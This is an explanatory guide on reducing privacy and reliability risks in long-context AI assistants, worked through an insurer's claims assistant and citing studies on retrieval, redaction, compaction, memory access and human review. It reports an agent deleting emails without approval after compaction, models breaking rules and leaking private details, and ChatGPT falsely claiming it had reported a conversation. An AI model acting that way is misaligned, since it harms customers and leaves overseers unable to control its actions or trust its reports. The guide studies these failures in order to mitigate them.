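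IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change to the product, such as a new model, system prompt or connection to another system. Scheduled checks can use a smaller set. The insurer might run only the 2,000- and 128,000-token cells each month, for about $940, and the full grid after a model update. It should also remeasure input lengths in actual use from time to time, because employees may upload longer files if a model has a larger context window.

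## Which measures reduce the risks, and what do they cost?

An organisation can reduce most of these risks by giving the model less text, controlling which memories reach it and having people check what it sends. Some of these measures have almost no downside, while others take staff time or make the assistant less useful.

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant reads files of 200,000 tokens, keeps information about customers between sessions, and writes to repair firms, doctors and other third parties. It might mention a customer's illness in a letter to a repair firm, or send a letter that an adjuster had told it to hold back. The insurer also has to consider copies of the files held by other companies, and customers who write to the assistant in distress.

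### Retrieving passages instead of whole files

The insurer could have software search each claim file and give the model only the relevant passages. The model then can't leak details it never received in a letter, but it also can't use a relevant passage that the search missed.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss with 162 questions about the manuals for three factory machines. Two small OpenAI models answered every question twice, once with all three manuals in the context and once with only the passages a search had found.

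| What the model received | Input tokens per question | Correct answers | Cost per question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three manuals | 247,754 | 73.1% | 11.8 cents | 4.7 seconds |
| Passages found by meaning | 8,399 | 65.4% | 0.45 cents | 5.4 seconds |
| Passages found by keyword | 8,569 | 60.8% | 0.46 cents | 5.1 seconds |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. Using whole manuals produced the right answer in 52 cases where search by meaning did not, but the reverse happened in 27, so more text did not always help. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher in every row, because the judge marked some answers wrong when they correctly said the manuals lacked the information.

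*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) is more favourable to retrieval. Models given a few retrieved pages scored 51% to 56%, about the same as the 52% for whole PDFs, while using roughly a tenth of the tokens. An agent that could search the document with six tools scored highest, at about 62%. The whole-PDF score is low mostly because the longest files exceeded the service's size limit and counted as failures, so it is weak evidence of how well models read long documents. However, an insurer could run into the same limit.

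Cost is a weaker reason to use retrieval than the table suggests. At Claude Fable 5.2's normal price, twenty questions about a 200,000-token file would cost $32 if the whole file were sent each time, compared with about $1.34 for retrieved passages. Prompt caching lowers the whole-file cost to about $2.76 if the questions come less than five minutes apart. Privacy is a better reason, although neither study measured leaks and retrieval can still return a private passage.

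Hamilton and colleagues suggest retrieving passages by default and using whole documents for questions that need evidence from several places. The insurer could, for example, use retrieved passages for letters and the whole file for the final assessment of a claim, where missing an exclusion could be expensive.

### Redacting identifiers

Redaction replaces names, phone numbers and other identifiers with placeholders before the text leaves the insurer. The insurer's software can then put the real values back into the reply. Separate prompt caches prevent one narrow type of leak with little downside, but redaction protects every copy the provider keeps, including any that a court or a buyer might later obtain.

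Replacing names with placeholders does much less to stop the model from disclosing private details to the wrong people. If the model mentions PERSON_1's epilepsy in a letter to a repair firm, the software will restore the customer's name, and the firm will learn that the customer has epilepsy.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four redaction designs on 100 invented résumés. The design that used only the applicant's known name and fixed patterns for details such as emails and phone numbers caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every referee's name. The other three added a language-processing model to find names and caught all the personal data. They took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé, while the call to the large language model took about nine seconds.

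Neither result applies directly to a claim file. The résumés averaged 523 characters and drew their referees from a list of only five names, whereas a claim file may mention dozens of witnesses, doctors and other drivers. A 200,000-token file has roughly 800,000 characters. If processing time grows in proportion to length, redacting it would take between 20 seconds and a minute, but the insurer would have to do it only once.

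The details that remain after redaction can also identify someone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify people from redacted text. An attempt succeeded if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name, or enough other details to have a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person. Averaged across the redaction tools, the model succeeded 44% of the time when the details appeared in standard form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. When the details were only implied, redaction reduced success from 32% to 28%. The benchmark used people with distinctive combinations of characteristics, so the rates would be lower for most customers.

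Tools that remove identifiers are more likely to miss at least one in a long file, because it contains more of them. When a text contained one direct identifier, the best tool missed it 1% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a file with 300 identifiers would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of retaining at least one.

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reduced leaks of ordinary personal data from 15.3% with redaction alone to 0.6% by also rephrasing text and answering simple requests on the user's own computer. Most of the reduction came from answering locally, since 94% of those requests never reached an outside provider. But a small local model is unlikely to handle a complicated claim.

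Redaction can also make a model's answers less useful. *Redakto* (2026) found no substantial loss in most cases, while a method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept 72% to 76% of the text's usefulness. That method also changes contextual details that a model with web search could use to identify someone. An insurer could remove account numbers and contact details with little loss of usefulness, but it may need a claimant's age, occupation and accident date to assess an injury.

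### Restarting sessions

Some deployers already limit session length. MagicSchool, which provides AI tools to schools, closes student chats after about 50 messages, partly to prevent "context drift". Since August 2025, ChatGPT has encouraged users to take breaks during long sessions (Shibu, 2025, *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*). A break may help the user, but it doesn't change the model's context if the conversation then continues.

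*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to undo the effect of a false claim that a user has pressed on a model. Withdrawing the claim, adding a system instruction to start afresh or asking the model to check its answer often failed. Deleting the history restored the model's normal answers in all 14 test pairs, and replacing it with a neutral summary did so in 11. The false claim apparently kept influencing the model as long as it remained in the context.

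Evidence from real conversations is less clear. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions and found that drift was rare at the start in five of six session types and most common in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of the assistant's turns to a peak of 38%. Shorter sessions might have avoided that peak, but the conversations most likely to cause drift may have happened to fall in the middle.

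Starting a new session for each claim is a sensible default for the insurer. It keeps one claimant's file out of another's letter and adds little work, because the assistant can reload the relevant file. Persistent memory can undo this benefit by carrying a false statement or private detail into the new session. Activation capping and the short reminders that Ding and colleagues tested can counter drift without a restart, but neither removes anything from the context.

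### Instructions lost in compaction

Using a separate session for each claim also makes compaction less likely. Five of the insurer's files would fill a million-token window, so an adjuster who worked through a day's claims in one session would soon trigger compaction. The resulting summary might omit an instruction not to send anything without approval.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an agent that suggested emails to delete. The user told it not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction.

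*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models. No model broke a rule while it was in the full context, but after one compaction the models broke it 30% of the time. Compliance fell far more for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, than for general safety norms, which models tend to follow even without instructions. Most of the insurer's rules would be company-specific and therefore more vulnerable.

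Estimates of how many instructions survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, though GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that in 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. But that figure includes descriptions of what to build, and the summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 37% of instructions about what not to do or touch.

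Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. But earlier compaction barely changed task scores in the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare. A deployer who tested only whether the agent finished its work would probably miss the lost rules.

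Keeping a rule outside the summary is cheap. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Copying a rule back into the context after every compaction reduced violations to zero. This took about 47 tokens, which cost less than a twentieth of a cent at Fable 5.2's normal price.

The system prompt can't include instructions that an adjuster gives later, during a session, so these need another method. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any standing instruction to a separate list. The list retained 90% to 95% of instructions and took at most about 13 seconds to compile for 100,000 tokens of history.

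A model may ignore a rule even when it is in the context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. The insurer should therefore build its most important rules into the tools. For example, the email system could block a letter until an adjuster approves it, so the assistant couldn't send it by itself even if the summary omitted the rule.

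### Deciding who may see a memory

The same principle can apply to private data. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that software decide which memories the model may receive before each call. Every memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and *A* is the memory's recorded audience, the software includes the memory only when

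*V* ⊆ *A*,

meaning that everyone in *V* also belongs to *A*. If the software can't tell who is present, it includes only public memories.

If a customer mentions a back injury in a conversation with an adjuster, the memory's audience is the customer and the adjuster. When a repair firm joins a later conversation, the software leaves the memory out of the model's context, so the model can't reveal the injury even if its judgement is poor.

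In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden memory entered the context, and every permitted memory remained available. Liu acknowledges that the design guarantees this result, because the software applies a fixed rule. The test confirms that the program follows the rule but does not show that the rule suits every deployment.

The rule would be too strict for the insurer in some cases and too loose in others. The repair firm needs the car's registration number, but the software would withhold it if the customer had given it privately. A new adjuster who took over the claim would face the same problem. Liu accepts this overblocking because avoiding it would require software to infer who ought to know what.

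However, the rule doesn't restrict what a memory is used for. It would let the assistant use the back injury in a sales email to the customer, who was present when the assistant recorded it. An adjuster working alone, with every memory available, could also ask for a letter to the repair firm. To prevent such uses, the insurer would have to count the letter's recipient as present and keep a separate list of the facts each kind of recipient may receive.

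### Grouping memories by subject

A milder approach gives the model all the memories but organises them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested this on seven models. A classifier placed each memory under a heading such as health, finance or employment, and could add new headings when none fitted.

| How the model received the memories | Used memories from an unrelated subject | Failed to use a helpful memory |
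|---|---|---|
| One plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Grouped, with new headings allowed | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar enough to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Grouping reduced inappropriate use of memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points without making the models less helpful. Filtering by similarity reduced it much more, but the models then usually failed to use memories that would have helped. Better privacy would not justify overlooking a customer's hearing loss when arranging a phone call, for example.

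Each test case had no more than 16 memories, so the results may not hold for a customer with hundreds. The insurer could make the headings more useful by withholding all memories under certain ones, such as health when the assistant writes to a repair firm. The study did not test this approach, which would fail whenever the classifier put a medical detail under the wrong heading.

### Training a model to judge what to share

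Fixed rules can't anticipate every case, so the model's judgement still matters. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human views about what an agent should share. They generated 1,350 scenarios containing personal memories and tool results, and collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people. For each assessment, a person compared two replies, marked any private details they leaked or necessary details they omitted, and explained the choice.

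During training, the model wrote several new replies to a scenario. A judge model was given the human comments on that scenario and compared the replies, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. Very short replies lost points, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

| Model | Leaked something private | Omitted something necessary | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
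| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a privacy prompt | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with a privacy prompt | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

Training roughly halved Nemotron's leaks, but about half of its replies still lacked necessary information. A stronger model with a privacy prompt leaked far less and left out necessary information far less often. For most deployers, choosing a better model and writing a careful prompt will be cheaper than training a small one. However, the prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 omit necessary details more often.

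The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had leaked, so leak rates would be lower in everyday correspondence. The method may be most useful to providers, or to a company that already fine-tunes its own model and wants to avoid the privacy loss that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

### Reviewing letters before they leave

The insurer can have an adjuster approve each letter to a third party. At two minutes per letter, 100,000 letters a year would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Reviewing only the letters about claims with medical or criminal records would cost less and cover the most damaging leaks.

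Reviewers will also make mistakes. In *PrivacyAlign*, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a reply leaked something only 78.4% of the time. If the assistant leaked a private detail in 1% of those 100,000 letters and reviewers caught four-fifths of the leaks, 200 letters containing leaks would still go out. Written rules for each kind of recipient should make decisions more consistent.

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to spot. Tamber and colleagues note that the annotators, who saw only the replies and not the tool results or memories, judged omissions mostly by comparing the two replies. An adjuster who sees only one letter can notice that it mentions an illness but may miss that it omits a deadline on page 212.

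Filters can help select material for review. An insurer's claim files, for example, describe assaults, arson and fatal accidents, so a strict filter may refuse legitimate work, and checking long files in chunks causes even more false alarms. If the insurer sends flagged text to a person instead of blocking it, a false alarm only delays the work.

### Handing distressed customers to staff

A customer whose house has burned down may tell the assistant that they can't go on. The assistant should give crisis information at once and alert a member of staff. The software has to create the alert itself, confirm that someone received it, and tell the customer when no one is available. Otherwise the assistant may claim to have alerted someone when it hasn't, as when ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation.

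Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when ChatGPT should create a safety summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. The insurer would need similar advice, because a permanent note that a customer once seemed suicidal could harm the customer if it affected a later claim.

False alarms are likely to take up most of the staff's time. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If an insurer's assistant had 20,000 users a week, the same rate would mean 30 people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 27 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. An insurer's customers may differ from ChatGPT's users, so a pilot should come before any decision about staffing.

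### Keeping incident records

When a letter does leak an illness, the insurer needs to know whether the model should have received that fact. Liu's design keeps a copy of the exact context for each call, links each memory to its source and records why the software allowed it. With those records, the insurer could tell whether access control failed or the model wrongly disclosed a fact it was allowed to receive, and could check whether an instruction was lost during compaction.

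Storage would be cheap, since 200,000 tokens take up less than a megabyte, but the insurer would have to protect and delete these copies just like the original files. For routine calls, it could record only the numbers of the pages and the labels of the memories it sent, and keep the full context only after an incident. Deleting the source file later would then remove most of the private data, but it would also limit what the insurer could reconstruct.

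### Measures compared

| Risk | Measure | Strength of evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant private details in letters | Retrieve passages instead of whole files | Good on cost and accuracy, indirect on leaks | The search can miss necessary text or return private text |
| Copies of personal data at other companies | Redact identifiers | Moderate, mostly from synthetic text | Remaining details can identify people, and letters can still leak |
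| Drift and false claims carried forward | Restart sessions | Moderate for false claims, weaker for drift | Persistent memory can bring the problem back |
| Instructions lost in compaction | Keep rules outside the summary | Strong that losses occur, good that this helps | The model can ignore a rule it still has |
| Memories reaching the wrong people | Check the audience before adding a memory | A proved rule, tested on 79 synthetic scenarios | Blocks some necessary facts and ignores purpose |
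| Memories used for unrelated subjects | Group memories by subject | Moderate, from one benchmark and seven models | Inappropriate use remains common |
| Poor judgement about what to share | Use a stronger model with a privacy prompt, or train on human judgements | Moderate, from human-labelled synthetic scenarios | Leaks continue, and some replies omit necessary facts |
| Leaks that other measures miss | Human review | Indirect | Reviewers disagree and can't easily see omissions |
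| Customers in distress | Hand over to staff | Weak | False alarms and staff availability |
| Repeated or unexplained failures | Keep incident records | Weak | The records create another store of private data |
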